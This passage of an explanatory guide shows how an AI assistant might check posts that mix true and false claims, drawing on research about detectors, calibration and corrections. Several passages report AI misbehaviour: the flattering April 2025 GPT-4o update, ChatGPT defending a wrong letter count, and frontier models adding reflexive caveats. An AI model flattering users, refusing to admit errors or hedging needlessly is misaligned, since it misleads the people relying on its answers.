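Google and OpenAI, for example, announced on 19 May 2026 that they were working together on watermarks, though a post saying so might look invented because the two are rivals. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a partnership with Google to put SynthID watermarks in images from ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's developer service. Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* names OpenAI among the companies adopting SynthID. OpenAI extended its watermarking to audio on 31 July. Neither of the May announcements mentions an investment or a jointly made image generator.

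### How a true deal gets inflated

Exaggeration often starts with a small change of wording. Gemini could not recognise ChatGPT's pictures at the time of the May announcements, and Simons reports that it still could not in October. Someone could easily conclude from the announcements that it could, since the pictures would carry Google's watermark. That claim would be correct about the SynthID Detector, which can read both companies' marks.

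The word "partner" is just as easy to stretch, because a company can be a genuine partner months before users can do anything new as a result. In July, Massin (2026) listed Apple and ElevenLabs among Google's SynthID partners in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*. When the detector opened to the public in October, support for Apple's marks was still to come, and ElevenLabs was not on Simons's list of supported services.

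The same thing could happen with Aldermoor and Pellin. The table shows how a post might exaggerate several kinds of deal they could have made.

| Actual deal | Inflated version | Evidence the larger claim would need |
|---|---|---|
| A three-month trial of Aldermoor displays in ten Pellin shops | "Pellin now sells Aldermoor watches everywhere" | An announcement extending sales to all shops |
| A licence for Pellin to use Aldermoor's step-counting software | "Aldermoor and Pellin have designed a shoe" | A product announcement from either company |
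| Aldermoor buys 5% of Pellin's shares | "Aldermoor has taken over Pellin" | A filing showing that Aldermoor controls the company |
| Joint sponsorship of a marathon | "Aldermoor and Pellin launch a running range" | A page listing the products |

In each case, the assistant can confirm the smaller claim and say what evidence the larger one lacks, without calling it impossible.

### When many pages copy one source

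Copied reports can look like independent confirmation, as with the story about Chinese cargo planes, so an assistant should follow links and attributions back to the original source. Pages that share unusual wording or the same mistake probably have a common origin.

Copying can also introduce errors. gen-ai.news' *Google Opens SynthID AI Detection to the Public* (2026), a summary that cites the technology site Engadget, says that the new detector requires no account and can reliably detect only images from Google's own tools. Twelve days earlier, Simons had reported that it also reads other companies' marks and requires a login. When he asked a Google representative about checking files without logging in, the representative said that users need a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. Simons's article includes information he obtained himself, so it deserves more weight than the summary, despite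 being older.

A page can also be accurate when published and wrong a few weeks later. EBU Spotlight's review described the SynthID Detector as open only to early testers and journalists, which was true until 7 October. When two pages conflict, an assistant should check whether the facts changed between their dates before concluding that one was wrong when published.

### When the event is only hours old

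In the first hours after an event, a reverse image search is most useful for showing that a picture is old. If a supposed photo of this morning's fire was online last year, it can't be a photo of this fire. If the search finds nothing, the picture could be a new photo or a new fake. Yu and colleagues point out that people may discover a small edit to a real photo only days later, when a reporter finds the original or the creator explains the change.

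The event is often easier to confirm than the picture. An airline, a fire service or a company's press office may put out a statement within hours, and an assistant can report what the statement confirms while treating the picture as unverified. It should also say when it checked, because a correct answer may be out of date within hours.

Product posts are easier to check because a company has good reason to announce what it wants to sell. If a shoe is supposed to be in shops on Friday and neither Aldermoor nor Pellin has mentioned it by Thursday night, their silence is evidence against the post. The same silence an hour after a factory fire would mean very little. Anyone can also check the shoe claim by looking in Pellin's shops on Friday.

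### When the assistant cannot search or cannot see the image

Without a search tool, an assistant can draw only on its training data and what the user provides. It shouldn't dismiss a product or partnership as fake just because its training data doesn't mention it. It can still look for contradictions within the post, such as a claim to have used a phone for three months when the post says the phone came out yesterday. It can also tell the user which announcement to look for and which details to compare.

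An assistant may also receive a link or a caption without the picture, which was one of OpenAI's objections to the Full Fact trial. It can't judge a picture from even a detailed caption. It can ask for the original file or suggest that the user upload it to one of the verification tools.

The claims in the text can often be checked anyway. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026) tested four older AI models on written claims from PolitiFact and Snopes. All four had the relevant text evidence and became less accurate when the researchers added an image. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.2% to 63.5% with an image that fact-checkers had used, and to 63.0% with one that a search system had picked. Llama 3.2's accuracy fell much further, from 49.6% to 46.2% and 41.2% respectively.

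Some claims can't be checked without the image. The researchers examined 112 cases in which adding an image changed whether GPT-4o was right, and judged the image necessary in 32 of them. For the shoe post, an assistant with only the caption can still confirm the partnership and look for an announced product or sale date, but it can't tell whether the photo is genuine.

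## Working out how sure to be about each part

The checks on the shoe post give much stronger evidence about some of its claims than about others. An assistant that combines that evidence into one confidence figure for the whole post will mislead the reader, even if its arithmetic is right.

### Why one figure for a post misleads

The probability that several claims are all true can't be higher than the probability of the least likely one. If an assistant is 98% sure of the partnership but thinks there is a 1% chance that the shoe exists, the chance that the whole post is true is at most 1%. The probability that the whole iPhone Duo post is true would also be near zero because, although the phone certainly exists, no customer could have owned one for three months.

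A single probability for the whole post can be correct but is easy to misread. If a post has at most a 1% chance of being entirely true, it has at least a 99% chance of containing something false. A reader who sees "99% likely to be false" will probably apply that to every claim in the post, including the partnership. Averaging the claims' probabilities is also misleading, because the average of 98% and 1% is about 50%, which suggests doubt about both claims when the assistant is nearly certain about each.

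A single confidence figure for a whole answer can also hide a model's mistakes about individual claims. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) tested seven open models on long answers and found that models that looked well calibrated on whole answers did worse claim by claim. For biographies written by Llama 3 8B, the most accurate way of estimating confidence was off by an average of 5.6 percentage points for whole answers and 10.0 points for single claims. One reason is that errors can cancel out. If a model gives a true claim 40% confidence and a false one 60%, its average of 50% matches the share of claims that are true, even though it is more confident in the false one.

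### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a claim after new evidence. It starts from how likely the claim was beforehand, then compares how often such evidence would turn up if the claim were true with how often it would turn up if the claim were false. For a claim H and evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

P(H) is the starting probability, and P(E | H) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true.

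For example, suppose a detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real photos, and that 30% of images like the shoe photo are fake. Out of 1,000 such images, the detector will flag 240 of the 300 fakes and 70 of the 700 real photos, so a flagged image has a 77% chance (240 out of 310) of being fake. If only 5% of such images are fake, the detector will flag 40 of the 50 fakes and 95 of the 950 real photos, and a flagged image has a 30% chance of being fake.

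The table gives these two results and three others. All the figures are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Starting chance | Chance of this evidence if the claim is true | Chance of it if the claim is false | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The photo is fake | The detector flags it | 30% | 80% | 10% | 77% |
| The photo is fake | The detector flags it | 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| The photo has a small edit | The detector doesn't flag it | 50% | 60% | 95% | 39% |
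| Two companies are partners | A search finds no announcement of week-old news | 30% | 5% | 100% | 2% |
| Two companies are partners | A search finds no announcement of hour-old news | 30% | 60% | 100% | 20% |

The first two rows have the same detector and result but different starting chances. There is no good measurement of how many of the pictures people ask about are fake, so an assistant has to estimate this from the type of picture and where it came from. It can try a low and a high estimate. If the answer changes as much as it does here, the flag isn't enough to tell whether the picture is fake, and the assistant should look for the original photo.

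The third row is for a detector that catches 40% of small edits and wrongly flags 5% of untouched photos. A clean result lowers the chance that a photo was edited only from 50% to 39%, so "no signs of editing found" would sound much more reassuring than it should. Real tools may be no better. The best of the 24 systems that Yu and colleagues tested correctly classified both the edited and the original picture in only eight of 20 pairs.

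The last two rows show when finding nothing counts as evidence. Suppose a post says that Pellin has also teamed up with a headphone maker, and the assistant finds no announcement. If a search would miss a real partnership only 5% of the time, the chance that it exists falls from 30% to 2%. If the news is an hour old and a search would miss it 60% of the time, the chance falls only to about 20%. When the assistant searches again a week later, the new result should replace the old one. Both searches look in the same places, so counting them as separate evidence would overstate the case against the partnership.

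Each result applies only to the claim in its row. For example, a 77% chance that the shoe photo is fake doesn't mean there is a 77% chance that the shoe doesn't exist.

### Why two detectors that agree are not two witnesses

Suppose a second detector, with the same error rates as the invented one above, also flags the photo. If the two detectors made their mistakes independently, the second flag would raise the chance that the photo is fake from 30% to 77%. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 30%. Most real pairs probably fall in between.

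Yu and colleagues found that all ten of their dedicated visual detectors missed the same 94 of the 600 AI images. If the detectors had made their mistakes independently, their individual miss rates imply that only about 23 images would have been missed by all ten. All eight general-purpose models missed the same 89 images, compared with fewer than two expected if their mistakes were independent. Some fakes are harder to spot than others, and systems built in similar ways tend to miss the same ones. A user who gets "looks real" from several chatbots therefore has much less evidence than the number of answers suggests.

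A second check is more useful from a different kind of tool, because different kinds of tools share fewer mistakes. Gemini caught 45 of the 94 fakes (48%) that every visual detector had missed, not far below its 60% on the whole collection. B-Free, one of the visual detectors, caught 33% of the fakes that Gemini missed, compared with 36% overall.

Asking the same assistant again is even less useful. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 trivia questions, then asked each question three more times. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine wrong answers all three times, and Sonnet repeated two of its eight.

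### Four kinds of "not confirmed"

"I couldn't confirm this" can mean that a claim is false or that the assistant knows nothing about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give a formal way to separate the two. A statement counts as true if there is enough support for it, as false if there is enough support for its opposite, and as neither if there isn't enough support for either. They apply this to what a model learned in training, but it works equally well for evidence from a search.

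Suppose the assistant requires 95% support before calling anything true or false. It can call the partnership with a 2% chance false, because the opposite has 98% support. It can't call the partnership with a 20% chance true or false, even though the searches for both partnerships found nothing.

"Neither" covers three of the four findings below, so it is still too broad to help readers much. They need to know whether to wait, look elsewhere or give up.

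| Finding | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False | There is strong evidence against the claim, or a thorough search failed to find something that a true claim would almost certainly have left behind | A customer had used an iPhone Duo for three months by 10 September |
| No evidence found | The assistant looked in suitable places and found nothing either way, but a true claim could easily have left no trace yet | Aldermoor and Pellin are secretly developing a shoe |
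| Evidence conflicts | Independent sources of similar quality disagree about the same claim at the same date | Pellin says the shoe is coming and Aldermoor denies it |
| Cannot be checked | The evidence doesn't exist, is private, or is out of this assistant's reach | What Sabrina Carpenter privately thinks of Palantir |

An assistant should use the label "evidence conflicts" sparingly. An anonymous post that contradicts a company's regulatory filing doesn't justify that label, because the filing is much stronger evidence.

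"Cannot be checked" needs a reason, because a user can supply a missing picture but can do nothing about evidence that doesn't exist yet.

None of the last three findings means "false". Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, built a fact-checking system on GPT-5.4 that could answer "uncertain" as well as "confirmed" or "refuted". It answered "uncertain" for six of 95 claims, and three of those six were true and three were false. Six cases are too few to establish a rate, but a reader who took "uncertain" to mean "probably false" would have been wrong in half of them.

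### How well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

A simpler approach would be to have the model rate its confidence as a number. Recent studies differ on how reliable these ratings are, partly because they tested very different models and questions.

The most favourable results come from large models answering short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. It graded the probabilities with the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, roughly level with a human volunteer who had internet access. Five of the 15 models did worse than if they had guessed at random and always stated 25%.

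The paper stresses that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the two models' calibration scores were the same to three decimal places. The differences among the other models are more informative. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models, had the worst score by a wide margin, and nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%. A recent model from a leading company may therefore still state its confidence inaccurately.

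Some of the questions had answers that no model could have looked up or worked out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The best models gave their guesses low probabilities, in fact slightly too low. That is encouraging for claims that can't be checked, although guessing is easier to recognise in a multiple-choice quiz than when judging a plausible post.

Meyer and colleagues looked at single claims within longer answers, which is closer to judging a post. DeepSeek Flash wrote 100 claims about people's lives and gave its confidence in each. Its confidence averaged 92% for the 83 claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for the five that Wikipedia contradicted. Five errors are not enough for a reliable estimate, but few readers would treat a claim at 83% very differently from one at 92%. When the researchers reworded their request for confidence in the same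 trivia answers without changing its meaning, the confidence crossed an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of the answers.

Smaller and open models' stated confidence is much less reliable. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that small models' stated confidence on a hard test was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), four families of open models stated higher confidence in fabrications than in correct answers. When one correct answer and one fabrication are picked at random, the correct answer has the higher confidence only 28% to 36% of the time. For the short trivia answers in Meyer and colleagues' study, the equivalent figures were 94% and 96%.

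In *Scaling Truth*, Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 5,000 claims that professional organisations had fact-checked in 47 languages. The smaller models were more confident but less accurate than the larger ones, so a reader who preferred the assistant that sounded surer would tend to pick the less accurate one.

Web search can make overconfidence worse. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with and without search. On one set of questions, training the model to search raised its accuracy from 15.5% to 43.1%. But on questions it got wrong in every version of the test, its average confidence rose from 88% to 95%. Tools that run code had the opposite effect on maths problems. The researchers attribute the difference to the noisy information that searches return and the definite feedback that code gives. With the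 shoe post, finding coverage of the partnership could make a model surer about the shoe.

The effect may not apply to larger models. Yang also tested GPT-5.4 with ordinary web search, and the model's stated confidence was within about one percentage point of its accuracy on average. But the claims were easy, and the model got 96.8% of them right without searching.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated estimate of whether an answer is right, but that the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the models so that their stated confidence followed this estimate reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. Until ordinary assistants are adjusted in a similar way, they should base their confidence in a claim mainly on the evidence, such as who announced the partnership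 and how likely a search was to find it. Meyer and colleagues suggest using a model's stated confidence to decide what needs checking, which seems sensible.

### Whether hedging makes an answer useless

A person who asks whether a shoe is real wants to know whether to buy it, and may get little from an answer full of "possibly" and "it appears". This objection to hedging is partly right. In Yang's test, the system that could say "uncertain" was correct on 97.8% of the claims it answered, while the version with ordinary search answered every claim and was correct on 97.9%. Both made two mistakes, so answering "uncertain" on six claims did not reduce the total number of errors.

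But people do respond to stated uncertainty. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans to judge how likely answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old, were to be correct. When participants saw the models' ordinary explanations, they were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would have put more trust in the right one only about 60% of the time. The models' internal probabilities would have been higher for the right one at least 75% of the time.

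In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants trusted answers that began "I am sure" the most, followed by "I am somewhat sure" and then "I am not sure". Longer explanations raised trust but didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. So if an assistant says "I'm not sure" and then gives three paragraphs of reasons, the added length could undo much of the warning.

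Steyvers and colleagues found that people's trust tracked accuracy more closely when the wording of a model's responses matched its internal confidence. They showed this by selecting responses in which the two already matched, not by running a separate trial. Hedging was useful in this analysis because it varied with the model's confidence. If an assistant attaches "may" to everything, including the announced partnership, readers can't tell which parts are doubtful.

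The exact wording also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while the more impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well.

Their own experiment shows a risk in giving confidence figures for parts of an answer. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions along with an AI model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no confidence figures. The others saw a figure for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning, or for each word. People who saw figures for each step checked less. They clicked the links provided on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without figures, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Figures for each word made people agree with the AI more often. None of the three displays significantly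 changed how often people chose the right answer.

This doesn't show that separate verdicts on the shoe and the partnership would have the same effect. The figures in the experiment described steps towards a single medical answer, and they came from GPT-4o mini, which was often confident when wrong. But a percentage beside each claim in a post could make readers think someone has already checked it, and so discourage them from opening the announcement. It would also look far more precise than most of the estimates behind it.

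Links only partly solve the problem. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research in which sources made people rely less on wrong answers, while explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites a study in which citations raised trust even when they gave weak support. Placing a link to the partnership announcement beside a sentence about the shoe could likewise raise trust in that sentence.

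The strongest evidence for the objection is that people often don't make better decisions even when they get better at judging when to trust an AI. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, people's answers didn't become more accurate even when the wording matched the model's confidence. Most participants didn't know enough to answer the questions themselves, so they couldn't tell which answer was right just from learning that the AI might be wrong.

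People asking about posts, by contrast, can often wait. Someone who learns that the partnership is confirmed but that nobody has announced a shoe doesn't need to work out the truth about the shoe on her own. She can keep her card details to herself and wait for Pellin to announce one. Stated uncertainty should be more useful when people can wait, though none of these experiments tested that.

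## Writing the answer

By this stage the assistant has established that the shoe photo is fake, the partnership is real, and nobody has announced a shoe. It still has to decide what to put first, how to word it and what to leave out. Research on corrections helps with these choices, although most of it tested claims that were entirely true or entirely false.

### The order of a reply

1. Answer the question in the first sentence, and name the thing the answer is about. In reply to "is this real?", a bare "no" covers the whole post. "The shoe photo is AI-generated" covers only the photo.
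2. Name every fabricated part. "The Friday sale date and the credit to Pellin's press office are made up too." Readers may trust whatever the reply leaves out.
3. Confirm the real basis as plainly as you rejected the fake. "Aldermoor and Pellin did announce a partnership this week" is better than "there may be some truth to the partnership", which makes a well-supported fact sound doubtful.
4. Say what is unknown and why. "They haven't named any products, so they could still make a shoe together."
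5. Put each piece of evidence beside the claim it supports. The link to the announcement belongs with the sentence about the partnership.
6. Say what would change the verdict. "A product page from either company would change this" tells the reader what to look for.

If the user asked whether the two companies are really partners, the third item moves to the front.

### Why the fabricated part comes first

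The most widely used advice on corrections is to lead with the fact. *The Debunking Handbook 2020* (Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, 2020), a consensus guide by 22 researchers, recommends four steps: state the fact, warn that a false claim is coming and mention it once, explain how it misleads, and repeat the fact.

For the shoe post, following the handbook's advice means opening with the fact that someone made the picture with an image generator and neither company has announced a shoe. That fact contradicts the post, just as the handbook's own example opens with the fact that humans are causing global warming, which contradicts the myth that modern climate change is natural. Opening with "Aldermoor and Pellin are partners" would be an easy mistake. The partnership is real, but it contradicts nothing in the post. It made the shoe believable, so opening with it risks the half-truth effect.

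Barchetti and colleagues also advise starting with the false part. This is a sensible precaution, but their experiments did not test it.

Whether the verdict comes before or after the claim seems to matter less. Pillai, Brown-Schmidt and Fazio (2021), in *Does wording matter?*, compared fact-checks that put the verdict first ("No, X did not do Y, as A claims") with fact-checks that put it last ("A claims X did Y. This is false"). In the first of three experiments, 100 people read 16 PolitiFact tweets and then rated 32 claims, half of them new, from "definitely false" to "definitely true". The fact-checks made their ratings more accurate, and the two formats worked about equally well. In the later experiments, people still remembered the verdicts after one week and had begun to forget them after three. They forgot both kinds at similar rates, although Pillai and colleagues had predicted that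 a verdict would be remembered better if it came first.

However, Pillai and colleagues describe an experiment by Brashier and others in which people judged headlines more accurately a week later if they had seen a "true" or "false" label just after reading each one, rather than before or during reading. One explanation is that readers form a guess and remember the label better when it surprises them. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns the wording of a single message and the other the timing of a label. In any case, a person who asks an assistant about a post has usually read it already, so they see the verdict after the claim however the assistant phrases it.

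### Giving the reader something to believe instead

People often keep using false information after they have accepted that it is false. Researchers call this the continued influence effect. In an example from Lewandowsky and colleagues, someone hears that a relative got food poisoning at a restaurant, learns that this was a mistake, and still avoids the restaurant. A reader of the shoe post might accept that the photo is fake but still tell a friend a month later that Pellin does something with watches in shoes.

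The handbook recommends replacing the false explanation with a true one, which should explain the same thing and be no more complicated. For the shoe post, the reader needs to know where the picture came from if not from Pellin, and "someone made it with an image generator after the partnership was in the news" is enough.

A replacement may also be easier to remember than a denial. Pillai and colleagues describe a theory that a person who reads "they do not feel cold" stores "they feel cold" with a tag marking it as false. If the tag fades first, she is left with the opposite of what she read. Under this theory, "The iPhone Duo in the picture isn't really damaged" depends on such a tag, while "Someone used AI to add damage to a picture of an iPhone Duo" describes what happened without needing one. The experiments on word order did not test this comparison.

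The assistant shouldn't invent a motive to complete the explanation. According to the handbook, corrections work best when people are suspicious of the source or intent behind the false claim, so an assistant might write that scammers created the shoe. Without evidence, that would add a new false claim to the correction. The assistant can write that "someone" created it instead.

### Whether repeating the false claim does harm

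For years the standard advice was to correct a myth without mentioning it. ThinkProgress' *The Debunking Handbook Part 2*, an extract from an earlier edition of the handbook, recommends leaving the myth out altogether if possible. Schwarz, Newman and Leach argued in *Making the truth stick & the myths fade* (2016) that articles listing myths beside facts could backfire by making the myths more familiar. In their example, US health officials set up a hotline in 2000 to deny a hoax about flesh-eating bananas, and the effort apparently made some people more inclined to believe it.

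The 2020 handbook reverses this advice. Lewandowsky and colleagues report that exhaustive attempts to produce a backfire effect through familiarity alone had failed, and that repeating the myth once, just before the correction, helps people update their beliefs. Newman is an author of both publications, so this looks more like researchers changing their minds as evidence came in than a dispute between rival groups. The later view has better support. Pillai and colleagues tested the old worry under demanding conditions, because they mixed repeated claims with new ones, which makes familiarity more noticeable. Fact-checks still made people's ratings more accurate.

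An assistant has even less reason to worry, because the user raised the claim. It can say clearly, once, which claim is false. It shouldn't keep repeating "the Aldermoor Pellin One", and it doesn't need to bring up other rumours about the companies that the user hasn't mentioned.

Pictures need similar care. Schwarz and colleagues warn that illustrating a false claim can make it easier to accept. If the assistant can display images, showing the undamaged original of the iPhone Duo picture is more useful than showing the fake again. Alternatively, it can show the two side by side with the added damage marked.

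### How much detail to give

Lewandowsky and colleagues recommend explaining why people believed the false claim, why it is now clearly wrong and why the alternative is right. They argue that this detail makes a correction last longer. They also report that in the only study to test directly whether too many counterarguments backfire, adding relevant ones generally reduced misconceptions further.

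Schwarz and colleagues seem to disagree, since they argue that a couple of reasons that come easily to mind persuade people more than many that don't. In one study they cite, people read about a historic battle and then listed ways it could have ended differently. Those who had to list ten found another outcome less likely than those who had to list two. But these people had to think up the reasons themselves, which is harder than reading them in a reply. A bigger concern for an assistant is that longer explanations raise people's trust in an AI's answer whether or not it is right, as Steyvers and colleagues found.

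Short corrections can work too. Pillai and colleagues describe earlier experiments with fact-checks of 140 characters. The simplest gave only a claim and a coloured "true" or "false" label. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate straight away but were much less effective after a week. A short reply is therefore enough for someone deciding today whether to order a phone, but less useful for someone who wants to understand a story she will keep hearing about.

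None of these experiments settles whether a precise label such as "altered photo" works better than "false". Pillai and colleagues used claims that were either true or false, and Pennycook and colleagues, in their study of sharing, compared headlines stamped "FALSE" with unstamped ones. The argument for the precise label is that it is accurate, whereas "false" is wrong about part of a mixed post. Researchers could easily test the two by showing people the same mixed post with one label or the other and later asking what they believe about each part.

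### Three replies about the iPhone Duo

Suppose someone had sent an assistant the picture of the damaged iPhone Duo on 11 September 2026, with its caption about three months of use, and asked, "Is this real?" The phone was not yet on sale. A credulous reply might read:

> Yes, the iPhone Duo is real. It's Apple's first folding phone. The picture shows heavy wear along the fold after three months, a common worry with folding screens, so you may want to wait before buying one.

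The first two sentences are correct, so a hurried checker might pass the whole reply. But in the third, the assistant accepts the picture, the three months and the conclusion about the fold.

A dismissive reply makes the opposite mistake:

> No, this is fake. The image is AI-generated and the post is misinformation. You can safely ignore it.

A separated reply deals with each part:

> The damage in this picture is almost certainly fake. Earlier copies show the phone with no visible damage, so someone seems to have added the worn fold with AI. The iPhone Duo is real, but Apple only announced it on 9 September and it doesn't go on sale until 23 October, so no customer has had one for three months. There's no independent evidence yet on how well the fold lasts, but reviewers' tests will be worth checking once the phone is out.

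The assistant would link the second sentence to the Lead Stories fact-check and the third to Apple's announcement. The table lists what a reader would probably believe after each reply, although no experiment has measured these beliefs.

| Claim | Evidence on 11 September | After the credulous reply | After the dismissive reply | After the separated reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple has a folding phone named the iPhone Duo | True | Believes it | May doubt it | Believes it |
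| A customer had used one for three months | False | Believes it | Rejects it without knowing why | Rejects it because of the sale date |
| The damage in the picture is real | False | Believes it | Rejects it | Rejects it |
| The fold wears badly | Unknown | Believes it | Probably thinks the fold is fine | Knows there is no evidence yet |

The last row matters most to a buyer, and both of the short replies get it wrong.

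Someone who wants only two sentences could get this:

> The worn fold in this picture is almost certainly fake, because earlier copies show no damage. The phone is real but isn't on sale until 23 October, so nobody can tell you yet how well the fold lasts.

This version leaves out the announcement date, the advice to wait for reviews and how someone made the fake. It keeps one piece of evidence about the picture, and the sale date, which disproves the claim of three months' use and explains why the durability is unknown. Links can stay because they add almost no length. If the assistant has room for only one sentence, it should address the claim the user is about to act on.

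An assistant answering the same question today should change the sentence about the evidence. It could write, "Apple has since acknowledged that some inner screens cracked near the hinge, but that's a different fault from the gradual wear in this picture."

Not every question needs an answer in parts. In *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, Horn (2026) complains that recent OpenAI and Anthropic models add small caveats or disagreements by reflex when the right answer is simply "yes" or "no". He quotes Claude Opus 5.5 calling a literal claim wrong but "a weaker version of it" plausible. This is one user's impression, but a reply that separates what is true in a post from what is false has the same structure, and a model trained to write such replies might start calling every post partly true. If neither the shoe nor the partnership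 existed, the assistant should say so without adding caveats.

### When the question contains the mistake

Someone might ask, "Why does the iPhone Duo's fold wear out after three months?" The assistant should correct the premise first: "There's no evidence that it does. The picture going around is almost certainly altered, and the phone isn't out yet." If the assistant began by explaining how folding screens wear and left the correction for the last paragraph, anyone who stopped reading early would take the premise as confirmed.

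People who ask such questions often haven't noticed the premise. Schwarz and colleagues cite a demonstration in which most people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know the story is about Noah. They concentrate on answering and overlook the background detail. Lewandowsky and colleagues also cite a study in which questions that only hinted at a conspiracy about the Zika virus led a significant number of people to believe in it. A user may therefore have picked up the idea about the fold from someone else's question, and the assistant can correct it without assuming she believes it.

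It helps to distinguish a false premise from an unsupported one. On 11 September, the claim that a customer had used the phone for three months was false, so an assistant could answer "that's not true". The claim that the fold wears badly was only unsupported, so "nobody knows yet" would be more accurate. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that an August 2026 update to the company's written guidance for its models clarified how to handle "false or unsupported premises", but they do not describe the new rule.

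A user may also wrongly assume that the real facts behind a fake post are false. If a user asks "Why did Aldermoor and Pellin lie about working together?", the assistant should answer that they didn't lie, because the partnership is real and somebody else posted the fake shoe photo.

### When the user insists the photo is real

Assistants can fail here by giving in to the user or by refusing to admit a mistake. An April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o became notorious for flattering users and agreeing with them. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow their developers' written rules, cites that update as an example of a model departing from those rules. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, describes a viral video in which ChatGPT miscounted the letter "e" in a word and then defended its answer when challenged.

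The assistant should reconsider its answer when the user offers new evidence, but not when they only repeat that "it's definitely real." If the user says "My cousin took it, and here's the original file," the assistant should examine the file and be ready to find that it was wrong, as Grok was when it dated a new photo of Mitch McConnell to 2023.

Often the user and the assistant are talking about different claims. A user who says "but it IS real, I saw it on Apple's website" is right about the phone. The assistant can agree with that and return to the damage: "You're right that the phone is real, and this probably started as a genuine picture of it, but someone added the damage." This reply also explains why the picture looked convincing, which Lewandowsky and colleagues recommend including in a correction.

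If the user still disagrees, the assistant can offer evidence she can check herself, such as the sale date on Apple's website. The handbook notes that people who distrust official sources on a topic may reject even generally trusted organisations, so a fact-checker's verdict alone may not help. It also advises against stigmatising people for holding a false belief. A polite correction is unlikely to strengthen the belief, since researchers have found that kind of backfire to be uncommon. After restating the evidence once in different words, the assistant can say that they disagree and move on, because a third explanation is unlikely to persuade her.

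### When the post is a joke

For the picture of three celebrities with Palantir's branding, a good reply would be: "This isn't a real Palantir ad. A satire account added the company's branding to a photo from the set of a Sabrina Carpenter music video." The second sentence gives the user a true explanation to replace the false one and shows that the poster was probably joking.

Calling the post "disinformation" would be a mistake, because that word means a deliberate attempt to deceive. Saying "it's just satire" without correcting the false claim would also be a mistake, because the user may already believe the advertisement exists. Lewandowsky and colleagues note that people can pick up misconceptions even from obviously fictional material.

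### When the image will not open

The assistant should first say that it hasn't seen the picture, then answer what it can: "I can't open the image, so I can't tell whether it's been altered. The caption can't be right about a customer, though, because the phone doesn't go on sale until 23 October."

A reply that skips the first sentence and calls the picture fake might be correct, but it would misrepresent what the assistant had done. OpenAI says the August update added a section to its guidance named "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which seems to clearly apply when an image is missing.

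### When money depends on the answer

If someone is about to buy the shoe through a link in the post, the assistant should start with the warning: "Don't order from that link. Neither company has announced this shoe, and the photo is AI-generated." The assistant can leave the partnership until the third sentence but should still mention it, so that a buyer who later sees the announcement doesn't doubt the warning.

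The answer needs a different emphasis for an investor, who may be thinking of buying Aldermoor shares because of the shoe. The real partnership matters to her as much as the fake shoe, so the assistant could say, "Neither company has announced a shoe, so the post gives you no reason to expect sales from one. The partnership is real, but the companies haven't said what it covers or what it's worth."

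OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since replaced by a newer edition, asks models to give information on financial questions without definitive advice. In its example, a user asks whether to buy Acme shares. The approved answer declines to give direct advice, mentions index funds and a licensed professional, and offers to set out the case for and against buying. An answer that only declines counts as a violation. That seems right, but the approved answer opens with what the assistant can't do. When a fake post about a product has prompted the question, the most useful first sentence is that no such product has been announced. This is a fact, not financial advice, so it doesn't need a disclaimer first.

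### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI revised its published guidance, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. The new edition has five main values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. For a mixed post, this supports saying which part is unknown and not implying that the assistant checked something it didn't.

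The value of human agency applies to both the buyer and the investor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes guidance for the model to consider how a user might respond to "relevant information" and "overlooked consequences", while leaving the decision to the user. If a buyer asks only whether a photo is real but has mentioned that she is about to order, the assistant should therefore tell her about the sale date too. It shouldn't exaggerate the doubts to stop her from buying.

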